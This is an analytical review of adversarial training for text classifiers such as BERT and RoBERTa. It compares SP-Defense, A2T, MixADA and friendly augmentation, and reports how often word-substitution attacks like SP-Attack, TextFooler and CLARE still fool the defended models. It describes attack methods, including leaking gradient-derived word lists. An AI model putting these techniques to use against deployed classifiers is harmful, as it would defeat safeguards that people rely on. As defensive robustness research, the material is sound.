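Xu and colleagues don't give the odds of the three options for the second half of the batch. The module's documentation doesn't give them either, and the library's overview page, Data to AI Lab's *Fibber*, doesn't mention the scheme. If the options are equally likely, the 20,000 batches divide as follows:

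| Kind of sentence | Average per batch of 32 | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 16 | 1/2 | 320,000 |
| Original | 5.3 | 1/6 | 107,000 |
| Random | 5.3 | 1/6 | 107,000 |
| Special-word | 5.3 | 1/6 | 107,000 |

With other odds, original text could make up anything from almost none of the batch to almost half of it.

It also matters whether the random choice is made for each sentence or once for the whole half-batch. With a separate choice for each sentence, only about 30 of the 20,000 batches would contain no original text, compared with two-thirds of them if one choice covered all 16 sentences. The average share of original sentences would be the same, but a single choice could let the classifier drift further from ordinary text between batches that contain originals.

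The one-sixth share applies only to the second stage of training. The first stage uses 640,000 original sentences, counting repeats, so original text makes up about 58% of the two stages together.

Because the number of batches is fixed, small datasets get far more augmentation per sentence. AG News has 120,000 training stories, so the second stage goes through them about five times and makes two or three gradient-based versions of each. MR has only about 8,500 training sentences in the split that Yoo and Qi use, so the second stage would go through them 75 times and make about 38 gradient-based versions of each, using a classifier that keeps changing.

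### A2T's share, and what happens when it changes

Yoo and Qi write their training objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha \, L(\theta, x', y) \right],$$

where $x'$ is an adversarial version of $x$ and $\alpha$ is the weight on its loss. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and leave tuning it to future work.

The formula suggests an equal division between original and adversarial text, but that would require an adversarial version of every training text. In practice, Yoo and Qi set a target, $\gamma$, for the number of adversarial texts per epoch as a fraction of the training set. Their usual value is 0.2, so an epoch contains 1.2 texts for every original, and a sixth of them are adversarial. More generally, the adversarial share of the total weight is

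$$\frac{\alpha\gamma}{1 + \alpha\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, the defender would have to raise $\alpha$ to 5 to give adversarial text half the weight.

The total numbers of altered sentences differ even more than the shares. On MR, A2T's three adversarial epochs contain at most about 5,100 adversarial texts, while SP-Defense generates more than 530,000 altered sentences. Comparing A2T with SP-Defense therefore can't show which share is better.

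Yoo and Qi varied $\gamma$ from 0 (no adversarial training) to 1 for BERT on IMDB and measured robustness with the A2T and A2T-MLM attacks. The classifier trained with $\gamma = 0.2$ was the most robust, but the exact value made little difference, so they recommend a small one to save time.

The higher settings of $\gamma$ may have been almost identical in practice. A2T attacks each training text at most once per epoch and discards failed attacks, so its success rate limits how many adversarial texts it can collect. On IMDB, the attack succeeds on 42.9% of the test reviews that ordinary BERT labels correctly, or about 40% of all test reviews. If the rate is similar on training reviews, every $\gamma$ from 0.4 to 1 would produce about the same data in the first adversarial epoch, and at most 29% of it would be adversarial. After A2T training, the attack's success rate falls to 12.7%, so later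 epochs may not reach the usual target of 20%.

This could explain why raising $\gamma$ changed so little. It also means we can't tell from the experiment whether a classifier would do better or worse with five-sixths of its training text altered, as in SP-Defense.

The share of altered sentences is also a poor guide to how strongly they affect training. With two labels and cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the correct label has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives that label. A sentence that fools the classifier, with $p = 0.2$, has a gradient of size 0.8. An easy sentence, with $p = 0.95$, has one of size 0.05, so it takes 16 easy sentences to match the one that fools the classifier. Because SP-Defense doesn't check its swaps, some of the 16 gradient-based sentences in each batch may be easy and so contribute much less to training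 than their share of the batch.

### Other ways to mix

Many of these designs began with image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave equal weight to the loss on each image and the loss on its altered version. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, fixed the number of altered images in each batch and gave them a separate weight. If $k$ of the $m$ examples in a batch are altered and each has weight $w$, their share of the total weight is

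$$\frac{wk}{(m-k) + wk}.$$

If 16 of the 32 sentences in a batch are altered, and each altered sentence has a weight of 0.3 while each original has a weight of 1, the altered sentences make up 23% of the total weight. A defender can therefore show the classifier many altered sentences while limiting their influence.

A defender must also decide whether to add altered texts to the originals or replace originals with them. A2T adds them, so every epoch still includes the full training set but takes longer. SP-Defense replaces originals within a batch of fixed size. One of the general-purpose defences in MindSpore's software (2019) does the same, by default replacing half of the samples with adversarial ones. *MPAT* (2024) goes further, using altered texts as input in place of the originals and adding small shifts to their embeddings.

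The share of altered text varies enormously between the schemes in the studies above:

| Scheme | How it includes altered text | Altered share |
|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 1,000 reviews added to 25,000 | 4% |
| A2T | Up to one text for every five originals | up to 17% |
| Ivgi and Berant, fresh attacks | Half of each batch | 50% |
| Jia and colleagues, random augmentation | Four copies of each original | 80% |
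| SP-Defense, second stage | 27 of 32 sentences, with equal odds | 83% |
| SAFER | Random substitutions in every text | 100% |

We can't tell the best share from this table, because the schemes also differ in their attacks, datasets and classifiers. But the quality of the altered texts may matter more than their number. On IMDB, Ivgi and Berant got better results when fresh adversarial examples made up half the data than when 12 randomly altered copies of each review made up 92% of it.

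The balance could also change during training, since a classifier that has become robust to the altered texts may need fewer of them. For methods that shift embeddings, *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* separates the training objective into a clean loss and an adversarial loss, and reports a large gain in robustness with no drop in clean accuracy.

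### Interpolating between examples

MixADA, the method that Si and colleagues propose, doesn't keep original and altered examples separate. It blends the classifier's internal representations of two training examples, along with their labels. If the representations are $h_i$ and $h_j$, and the labels are one-hot vectors $y_i$ and $y_j$, the blended example is

$$\tilde{h} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j,$$

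where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Suppose $h_i$ comes from an original positive review, $h_j$ comes from an altered negative one, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The blended label is 70% positive and 30% negative, and the loss is

$$-0.7 \log p(\text{positive}) - 0.3 \log p(\text{negative}).$$

This loss is lowest when the classifier gives probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3, so training discourages overconfidence between the two examples. If both examples are positive, the blend is positive too, so blending an original with its altered copy would train the classifier to keep the same label everywhere between them.

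Si and colleagues' reason for blending is coverage, since a defender can blend any pair of examples in endless proportions without running another attack.

The drawback is that a blend usually doesn't correspond to any sentence. Attackers have to submit real words, so training on blends helps only if the classifier's smoother behaviour between examples carries over to the altered texts that attackers can write. Li and colleagues include MixADA in their benchmark of defences.

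### An experiment to test the split

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method at a time to find out what each contributes. The SP-Defense preprint, which Xu and colleagues last revised in July 2025, reports no ablation of the split or its components. The main text of their journal version, published the same month, uses the same recipe and reports no ablation either.

SP-Defense has a higher ρ on test sentences than random augmentation in every case, but the two differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the split between original and altered sentences. The undefended classifier stops training after the first 20,000 batches, so SP-Defense gets twice as much training, and some of the difference between them could come from the extra training alone.

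A better experiment would start every run from the same trained classifier and continue for 20,000 batches of 32. These eight mixtures would test the share of original text and the value of each component:

| Mixture | Original | Gradient-based | Random | Special-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five-sixths original | 26.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Half original | 16 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
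| SP-Defense, with equal odds | 5.3 | 16 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| No original text | 0 | 19.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SP-Defense without gradient-based | 5.3 | 0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| SP-Defense without random | 5.3 | 20 | 0 | 6.7 |
| SP-Defense without special-word | 5.3 | 20 | 6.7 | 0 |

The numbers are averages, so the experimenter would choose each sentence's type at random with the matching probability. The middle rows vary the share of original text but keep the altered kinds in the ratio 3:1:1. The last three rows each remove one altered kind and give its share to the other two, so the amount of original text stays the same.

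For each mixture, the experimenter would measure clean accuracy, ρ on test sentences, and the success rates of new attacks by SP-Attack, TextFooler and CLARE. To test special-word augmentation, they would also count how many successful attacks insert a word that is not in $V$. If removing this augmentation doesn't raise the count, then it isn't serving the purpose for which Xu and colleagues added it. Random augmentation may be the easiest part to drop, since a random swap seldom causes an error and the gradient-based half already covers the same vocabulary.

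AG News and MR would make a good pair of datasets, because special words are much more likely to make the label wrong for a film review than for a news story. Training on the eight mixtures for both datasets, with three random seeds each, would require 48 runs. At the speeds that Xu and colleagues report for SP-Defense, these would take about 60 hours, less than a third of the time they spent computing κ by brute force on AG News.

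## How well does the mixed scheme work?

SP-Defense makes one-word attacks much less successful and lowers clean accuracy only slightly. It protects far less well against attackers who can change several words, and its best results are against an attack that closely resembles the defence.

Xu and colleagues compared four versions of each classifier: no defence, random augmentation alone, A2T and SP-Defense. Random augmentation and SP-Defense each add 20,000 batches of training, so their comparison is fair in that respect. A2T adds three epochs, as Yoo and Qi recommend. On a small dataset this is much less training, about 31,000 sentences on MR compared with 640,000 for SP-Defense.

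The experiment covered AG News, MR, SST-2 and HATE. The main results are for BERT and distilBERT, and an appendix to the first preprint (January 2024) adds results for RoBERTa. Each attack used 1,000 sentences sampled from the test set.

### Results against SP-Attack

These are the BERT results, averaged over the four datasets. The last four columns are attack success rates.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | SP-Attack | TextFooler | BAE | CLARE |
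|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 87.6% | 64.6% | 35.3% | 86.4% |
| Random augmentation | 88.4% | 79.4% | 62.7% | 34.9% | 84.9% |
| A2T | 88.9% | 72.2% | 60.5% | 34.2% | 84.0% |
| SP-Defense | 88.7% | 57.2% | 59.9% | 31.6% | 80.5% |

SP-Defense raises BERT's average accuracy under SP-Attack from 11% to about 39%. Random augmentation alone lowers the attack's success rate by 8 points, and SP-Defense lowers it by another 22.

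Xu and colleagues report in the abstract of the journal version that SP-Defense lowers SP-Attack's success rate by 30.4 percentage points on BERT and 21.2 on distilBERT (written there as "30.4% and 21.2%"). SP-Attack therefore succeeds about 35% less often on BERT and 25% less often on distilBERT.

The averages hide a lot of variation. Here are SP-Attack's success rates for every classifier and dataset:

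| Classifier and dataset | No defence | Random | A2T | SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
| BERT, MR | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| BERT, HATE | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% |
| distilBERT, AG News | 89.9% | 69.5% | 64.8% | 43.1% |
| distilBERT, MR | 73.2% | 92.2% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| distilBERT, SST-2 | 85.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 73.0% |
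| distilBERT, HATE | 94.2% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 68.4% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 78.7% | 58.8% | 53.6% | 14.9% |
| RoBERTa, MR | 85.9% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 26.9% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 68.1% | 67.2% | 68.7% | 70.8% |
| RoBERTa, HATE | 86.1% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 32.3% |

SP-Defense has the lowest rate in ten of the twelve rows. The gains are largest on RoBERTa, where SP-Attack's success rate falls by more than 50 points on three datasets.

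One exception is RoBERTa on SST-2, where SP-Attack succeeds slightly more often after SP-Defense than before. The other is distilBERT on MR, where its success rate stays at about 73%. The undefended rate seems unusually low in that case. By other measures, undefended distilBERT is the weakest of the three classifiers on MR. It has the lowest ρ on test sentences, and CLARE can fool it with a single changed word more often than it can fool the others. Yet SP-Attack succeeds against it less often than against undefended BERT or RoBERTa, and much less often than against distilBERT with random augmentation. If the undefended rate had been about 90%, SP-Defense would have shown a clear gain here too.

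In the press coverage, Chandler reports one of the better results, writing that SP-Defense cut the attack success rate almost in half, from 66% under "competing methods" to 33.7%. These figures match the results for BERT on AG News, where the rate with random augmentation was 66.2%. The rate with no defence was 82.7%, so the total improvement was larger than the article suggests. But A2T was a stronger competitor than random augmentation, with a rate of 62.7%.

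Chandler adds that the improvement was as little as 2% in other applications, and reports Veeramachaneni's view that even this could affect millions of transactions. That would be true only if attackers targeted a very large number of texts, because an attack success rate covers only texts that someone has tried to alter. The gain can also be smaller than 2%. On SST-2, SP-Defense beats A2T by 0.7 points with BERT and does worse than A2T with RoBERTa.

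### When the attacker can change more words

The gains are much smaller against attacks that may change several words. On BERT, SP-Defense lowers TextFooler's average success rate by less than 5 points and CLARE's by about 6. Average accuracy under CLARE rises from about 12% to 17%.

These attacks often succeed by changing just one word, so the results can be split into one-word successes and the rest. In one place Xu and colleagues describe the one-word rates as coming from attacks forced to change a single word, but for undefended BERT on AG News and MR the numbers equal the ordinary success rate times the share of successes that changed one word. They therefore seem to be a simple count from the ordinary attacks. Averaged over the four datasets, the split for BERT is:

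| Attack | One-word successes, before → after SP-Defense | Successes with more changes, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 27.4% → 17.0% | 37.2% → 42.9% |
| BAE | 23.7% → 17.3% | 11.6% → 14.3% |
| CLARE | 49.7% → 32.3% | 36.7% → 48.2% |

SP-Defense lowers CLARE's success rate with one-word changes by 17 points, but CLARE regains nearly 12 of those points by changing more words. Attacks like CLARE add changes one at a time, so a classifier that withstands any single change may still be fooled by two or three together.

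An attacker can also choose the method that works best. Against undefended BERT, the best of the four attacks on each dataset succeeds 89.4% of the time on average. Against SP-Defense, the best attack is always CLARE, which averages 80.5%. For someone deciding whether to rely on a defended classifier, this 9-point fall is more informative than the 30-point fall for SP-Attack.

Some of CLARE's remaining successes shouldn't count against the classifier. When Xu and colleagues had people check sentences altered by CLARE, only 82% of the judgements on AG News and 83% on MR were that the original label still applied. They made this check when comparing attacks and report nothing similar for the defended classifiers, so we can't tell whether the attacks that still work after SP-Defense change the meaning more often than those that worked before.

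SP-Defense has no consistent advantage over A2T against TextFooler. It is about half a point better on BERT, slightly worse on distilBERT and 2 points worse on RoBERTa, where even random augmentation beats SP-Defense. The lack of a consistent advantage over A2T is understandable, because A2T trains on synonym substitutions much like TextFooler's. Against CLARE, SP-Defense beats A2T by 2 to 4 points on all three classifiers.

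The hate-speech classifiers benefit most. On HATE, SP-Defense reduces BAE's success rate against BERT from 37.9% to 24.9%, and CLARE's from 83.6% to 75.6%. This dataset accounts for almost all of the fall in BAE's average success rate, which drops by only about a percentage point or less on each of the other three.

### Is SP-Attack a fair test?

SP-Defense and SP-Attack both replace a single word and rely on the classifier's gradient. The test therefore favours SP-Defense over A2T, which trains on synonyms and may change several words at once.

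SP-Attack also tries only 50 words. In a 43-word news story, this gives 2,150 possible changes, a tiny fraction of what the full vocabulary would allow. If the attack fails, a word outside those 50 might still have worked.

CLARE's results show that this limitation matters. These are the success rates against RoBERTa with SP-Defense, on the three datasets where SP-Attack did worst:

| Dataset | SP-Attack | CLARE, one-word successes only |
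|---|---|---|
| AG News | 14.9% | 19.4% |
| MR | 26.9% | 40.8% |
| HATE | 32.3% | 34.9% |

Against undefended RoBERTa, SP-Attack succeeded far more often than CLARE on all three datasets (78.7% against 33.3% on AG News). After SP-Defense, CLARE finds more successful one-word changes than SP-Attack, which was built specifically to find them. The two attacks don't search for exactly the same changes, because CLARE can insert words as well as replace them. Even so, the 14.9% on AG News underestimates how often changing one word can fool the classifier.

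One possible explanation is that SP-Attack used an out-of-date list of words. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they chose a new set of 50 for each defended classifier. If they reused the words that worked best on the undefended classifier, the test would make the defence look stronger than it is, just as replaying stored adversarial examples would.

Some signs suggest that they did make new lists. The algorithm that estimates ρ also produces κ for every word, and they report ρ for each defended classifier, so they would already have had the κ values they needed. The *Benchmark* documentation for Fibber, the laboratory's software library, gives commands for loading a retrained classifier and attacking it again. Fibber also includes a class that appears to be SP-Attack, with a preparation step that takes the training set as input. However, this step is common to the library's attacks, and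 the documentation doesn't explain what it does in this one.

The strange result for distilBERT on MR also suggests, though again not conclusively, that new word lists were made for the augmented classifier. SP-Attack succeeded 73.2% of the time against the undefended classifier and 92.2% after random augmentation, and words chosen for the first would be unlikely to work that much better on the second.

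Even a new list might be poor, because κ is calculated on training sentences. After SP-Defense, ρ on MR's training sentences is 99.8% or 99.9% for all three classifiers, so the average word flips only one or two of the 1,000 sampled sentences. This leaves very little information for ranking words. The average word still flips between 16% and 20% of test sentences, so an attacker could probably choose better words by calculating κ on sentences from outside the training set.

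SP-Attack needs access to gradients to find its words, so Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider might calculate the list and leak it to others. On MR, estimating κ took 12,242 queries per sentence, or about 12 million for 1,000 sentences. Each attack then took 470 queries, compared with 1,460 for CLARE. At those rates, an attacker would need to alter about 12,000 texts before the list saved more queries than it took to build. If the defender retrains the classifier, the insider may have to calculate the list again.

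### How much does ρ really improve?

For BERT, ρ increases by an average of 14.6 percentage points on training sentences (the abstract again writes this as "%") and 8.7 points on test sentences. For distilBERT, the increases are 13.9 points on training sentences and 8.4 on test sentences.

The gap between training and test sentences is widest on MR. With SP-Defense, BERT's ρ is 99.8% on training sentences but only 83.1% on test sentences. With random augmentation, the figures are 98.2% and 80.7%. Both classifiers made many passes over MR's small training set, and may have learned the labels of particular sentences so well that changing a word no longer changes the prediction, which would not help with new reviews.

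For these estimates, Xu and colleagues left out punctuation and word fragments, reducing the vocabulary from about 30,000 entries to 20,000. On AG News, SP-Defense lowers the number of these words that can change the classification of an average test story from about 2,000 to 1,200. (Applied to all 30,000 entries, the same percentages would give about 3,000 and 1,800.) On MR, the number falls from about 4,600 to 3,400, so attackers still have many words to choose from on both datasets.

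The estimates could also be too favourable to SP-Defense. It trains the classifier on swaps chosen using the gradient, which might only make the gradient worse at identifying the swaps that still flip a prediction. The gradient-guided search used to estimate ρ would then miss more of these swaps, and ρ would rise without the classifier becoming more robust.

CLARE provides a check on this because it doesn't use gradients. If the rise in ρ were an illusion, CLARE's one-word successes shouldn't fall much. For BERT, the two measures compare as follows:

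| Dataset | Sentence and word pairs that flip (test set) | Relative fall | CLARE's one-word successes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 9.9% → 5.9% | 40% | 32.6% → 19.0% | 42% |
| MR | 22.8% → 16.9% | 26% | 59.6% → 41.7% | 30% |
| SST-2 | 23.4% → 19.5% | 17% | 57.6% → 43.4% | 25% |
| HATE | 28.6% → 7.5% | 74% | 49.0% → 25.2% | 49% |

CLARE has fewer one-word successes on every dataset, and on three of the four they fall by a larger proportion than the flips counted in ρ, so at least part of the improvement is real. On HATE, the estimated improvement in ρ is considerably larger than the fall in CLARE's successes, so some of it may come from a weaker search. This comparison is rough because ρ counts how many words flip a sentence, while CLARE succeeds if it finds one.

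Trying every word on the defended classifiers would give a firmer answer, but Xu and colleagues tried every word only on undefended BERT. At the speed they report for MR, checking 50 sentences on one defended classifier would take about six hours on one GPU.

### Which differences could be due to chance?

The results give one figure for each test, with no measure of how much it would vary if the classifier were trained again.

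The choice of test sentences adds some uncertainty too. An attack on 1,000 sentences skips those that the classifier already gets wrong, leaving roughly 800 to 950. Two success rates near 60% from separate samples of this size could easily differ by 4 or 5 points by chance. Using the same sentences for both tests would reduce this difference, but retraining would add more variation. The increase from 68.1% to 70.8% for RoBERTa on SST-2 is therefore not good evidence that SP-Defense does harm.

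The same caution applies to the small gains. Xu and colleagues point out that SP-Defense lowers the success rates of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE in 20 of 24 cases on BERT and distilBERT. Only eight of those reductions are larger than 5 percentage points, and five of the eight are on HATE. Some of the others are tiny, such as BAE's drop from 42.8% to 42.6% against BERT on SST-2.

The one-word results are much less likely to be due to chance, because they are so consistent. In all twelve combinations of classifier and dataset, SP-Defense has the highest ρ on test sentences and the fewest one-word successes for CLARE. TextFooler's overall success rate is lowest against SP-Defense in only four of the twelve.

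### Training time

SP-Defense takes somewhat longer to train than random augmentation and far less time than A2T. These are the times that Xu and colleagues report for BERT, in hours:

| Dataset | Random augmentation | A2T | SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1.1 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| MR | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| HATE | 0.7 | 13.6 | 1.4 |

A2T took nearly 11 times as long as SP-Defense on AG News, even though it trained on fewer sentences, because it has to find its examples by running altered texts through the classifier. Over the four datasets combined, it took nearly eight times as long to train BERT. On distilBERT and RoBERTa, SP-Defense protects no better than A2T against TextFooler, but its shorter training time would let a defender retrain the classifier much more often.

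## When does augmentation lower accuracy on ordinary text?

SP-Defense lowers BERT's accuracy on ordinary text by only 0.4 points on average, but some other schemes lower it by several times as much. The main cause is mislabelled training text, as when a word substitution changes "the food was good" to "the food was bad" but the sentence keeps its positive label.

The same swap does less harm in a longer restaurant review, such as "The food was good, the waiter remembered our names, and we have already booked again." Replacing "good" with "bad" makes the review odd, but most readers would still call it positive because the other details are positive.

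A few wrong labels may not change any predictions. Suppose $n$ training reviews correctly label "the food was bad" as negative, and augmentation adds $m$ copies labelled positive. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "positive", its total loss on these reviews is

$$-m \log p - n \log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = m/(m+n)$. With 30 correct reviews and 10 wrong copies, $p$ is 0.25 and the classifier still predicts "negative". With 40 wrong copies, $p$ is 0.57 and the prediction is wrong. The errors reduce confidence before they reduce accuracy.

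Unchanged clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence that altered texts have the right labels. *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses it to test whether altered texts keep their labels. Training on these texts changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.8 points. That is consistent with the paper's conclusion that most labels were still correct, but a sizeable minority could have been wrong.

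Longer training may not help either. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, bound the gap between the loss after $K$ training steps and the best possible loss on correct labels by a quantity of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} + \eta\sigma\Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels, $\Delta$ is the average size of the label error and $\sigma$ limits how steeply the loss can change. More training shrinks only the first term. The theorem assumes a convex loss and labels that were wrong before augmentation, so it applies to SP-Defense or A2T only by analogy.

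### Synonyms and language-model guesses

Yoo and Qi's two schemes, A2T and A2T-MLM, give the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in where the replacement words come from. A2T uses synonyms, which for "good" should rarely include "bad". A2T-MLM uses BERT's predictions, and "bad" fits the gap in "the food was ___" as well as "good" does. Yoo and Qi measured the accuracy of BERT classifiers on unaltered text from the dataset each was trained on and from another dataset. MNLI is a sentence-pair dataset like SNLI, with text from more varied sources.

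| Training data → test data | Ordinary training | A2T | A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → IMDB | 93.97% | 94.49% | 93.05% |
| Yelp → Yelp | 96.34% | 96.68% | 95.85% |
| MR → MR | 85.40% | 85.61% | 83.80% |
| SNLI → SNLI | 90.29% | 90.16% | 87.87% |
| IMDB → Yelp | 92.13% | 92.50% | 90.67% |
| Yelp → IMDB | 88.31% | 89.24% | 85.01% |
| MR → Yelp | 90.60% | 88.45% | 85.32% |
| SNLI → MNLI | 73.34% | 73.79% | 70.93% |

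A2T slightly improves accuracy in six of the eight rows, while A2T-MLM lowers it in all eight. However, A2T loses 2.2 points when the model is trained on MR and tested on Yelp, which is more than it gains in any row.

A2T-MLM lowers the sentiment classifiers' accuracy more on datasets they weren't trained on. When the classifier is trained on Yelp, its accuracy falls by 0.5 points on Yelp but by 3.3 on IMDB. Perhaps augmentation makes the classifier worse at distinguishing "good" from "bad", and it can compensate on its own dataset with cues that don't help elsewhere. RoBERTa shows the same general pattern, except that A2T-MLM slightly improves its accuracy when it is trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp.

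Accuracy falls most on short texts. When BERT is tested on the dataset it was trained on, A2T-MLM lowers its accuracy by 0.5 points on Yelp, 0.9 on IMDB, 1.6 on MR and 2.4 on SNLI. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, report a similar order for ordinary adversarial training, with drops of 0.2 points on IMDB, 0.5 on SST-2, 0.6 on MR and 1.7 on MNLI. Accuracy on sentence pairs probably also falls because changing "sleeping" to "sitting" can turn a sentence that follows from its partner into one that contradicts it.

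Some of the difference in accuracy between A2T and A2T-MLM could come from the number of altered texts each trained on. A2T probably trained on fewer, because its attack succeeds less often than A2T-MLM's when each is tested against its own classifier after training.

### Do altered sentences keep their meaning?

Human judgements support the explanation from mislabelling. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to read original and altered reviews and label the sentiment. The participants gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. The results varied greatly by attack:

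| Attack | Altered texts that readers labelled as in the dataset |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |

Readers could barely recover the original sentiment from BAE's and CLARE's texts, given that guessing between two labels would be right about 50% of the time. Both attacks use words from a language model, as A2T-MLM does.

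Xu and colleagues' annotators found the reverse order on MR, where CLARE's sentences kept their label more often than TextFooler's. The studies may disagree because their samples differed. Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced the number of changed words, which gave heavily altered texts more weight, while Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only above a similarity threshold.

Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks change the meaning. Their estimate is much harsher partly because of how they calculated it. They showed people a single swap with a few words of context and asked whether it preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 3% of BAE's reached an average rating of "somewhat agree". They then treated the swaps in a text as independent and required all of them to pass. Under this rule, a text attacked by TextFooler has a 24% chance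 of passing with one swap, about 6% with two and 1.4% with three. Many texts that fail this test would still keep their correct label.

Morris and colleagues tested whether higher-quality altered texts make better training data. Some of TextFooler's substitutions had clearly reversed the meaning, such as changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in an unfavourable review. The team raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences and added a grammar checker. On MR, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18 out of 5.

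One study added adversarial examples from TextFooler, or from a stricter attack, to the MR training set and trained BERT for ten epochs with five random seeds. TextFooler's examples lowered test accuracy a little, and the stricter attack's examples raised it slightly. But TextFooler supplied 7,382 examples and the stricter attack only 825, so the difference could come from the number of examples as well as their quality. Training on a random 825 of TextFooler's examples would have separated the two effects. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust.

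### Attacks select mislabelled texts

An attack keeps an altered text only if the classifier changes its answer, and a good classifier usually changes its answer when the true label has changed. The texts the attack keeps can therefore have a much higher proportion of labelling errors than the candidates.

Suppose an attack tries 1,000 altered texts, of which 50 have a new true label. The classifier correctly changes its answer on 45 of those 50 and wrongly changes it on 95 of the other 950. The attack keeps these 140 texts, and 45 of them (32%) have the wrong label, compared with 5% of all the texts tried. If the classifier were better and made only 45 mistakes on the other 950, half of the texts kept would be mislabelled.

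Yoo and Qi suspect that RoBERTa looks more vulnerable than BERT to A2T-MLM's attack because it generalises better. When the attack changes a text's true label, RoBERTa more often predicts the new label, which counts as a successful attack.

Like A2T-MLM, SSMBA fills gaps with a language model's guesses, but it doesn't select texts that fool the classifier. It left BERT's clean accuracy within 0.1 points of ordinary training on all four datasets. But RoBERTa lost about one point on MR with either method. SSMBA and A2T-MLM differ in other ways too, so selection may not fully explain the difference in accuracy.

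Hauser and colleagues' own defence also avoids this selection. For each batch, they use the gradient to find the most important words, up to 40% of the text, and replace them with random neighbours from a synonym-aware embedding space, favouring the less similar ones. They add the altered batch to the original without checking whether it fools the classifier. They compared this with training on TextFooler examples generated once, and with a different attack that generates fresh examples during training:

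| Training of BERT | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, TextFooler success | Yelp, clean accuracy | Yelp, TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Their augmentation | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| TextFooler examples, generated once | 94.3% | 56.2% | 96.7% | 95.1% |
| Fresh adversarial examples | 92.8% | 34.5% | 95.9% | 59.5% |

Hauser and colleagues' augmentation changes many words in each text, yet clean accuracy stays within about 0.2 points of ordinary training. Adversarial training on freshly generated examples protects better on AG News, but it lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points and took 160 hours instead of five and a half. On Yelp, they stopped the adversarial training before it had converged, so its results there may be too low.

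They also average the classifier's scores over eight randomly altered copies of the text at prediction time. This reverses most of the successful attacks and lowers clean accuracy by at most one more point. However, they tested this step only on attacks that had already been generated, not on attacks that search against the complete system.

### Stopping at the decision boundary

In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) undo the last change that a successful greedy attack made, which returns the text to the correct side of the classifier's decision boundary. They call this friendly adversarial data augmentation.

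To motivate their method, Zhu and colleagues trained BERT on altered SST-2 sentences alone, without the originals. When trained on sentences that had fooled an earlier classifier, the model was about 15% accurate on ordinary text. When the last substituted word in each sentence was restored before training, accuracy was about 93%. They conclude that training data across the decision boundary is extremely harmful.

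A simpler explanation is that the new classifier had learned something close to the opposite of the old one, since 15% accuracy on a two-label task is far worse than guessing. The old classifier was wrong about every training sentence, so reversing its answers would fit them all. On ordinary text, where the old classifier had 92.4% accuracy, reversing its answers would give 7.6%. Once the last words are restored, the old classifier is right about every sentence, so agreeing with it fits instead. The results might have been much the same even if every label had been correct.

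The difference between ordinary and friendly adversarial examples nearly disappears when the training data also includes the original examples, as it would in practice. Clean accuracy on SST-2 was 92.4% with ordinary training, 92.2% with ordinary adversarial examples and 92.7% with friendly ones. The gap between the two kinds of augmentation is about four of the 872 test sentences. When Zhu and colleagues also trained on small worst-case shifts of the embeddings, the gap was larger, at 90.9% for ordinary adversarial examples and 92.7% for friendly ones. Friendly examples also gave slightly more robustness, both with and without these shifts.

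The method is of little use against one-word attacks, because undoing the only change restores the original sentence. On MR, this would be the case for about half of TextFooler's successful attacks on BERT. The method also can't detect an earlier change that altered the true label but not the classifier's prediction.

### When only one label gets altered

Augmentation can lower accuracy on ordinary text even when the added examples are correctly labelled. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) trained detectors of toxic comments on toxic text that attacks had disguised as harmless. They used two models to filter out altered comments that were no longer toxic. For a DistilBERT detector, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell on ordinary comments from 81.4% to 79.2% with unfiltered examples and to 80.4% with filtered ones. A second detector lost 1.4 points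 with unfiltered examples and 1.2 with filtered ones.

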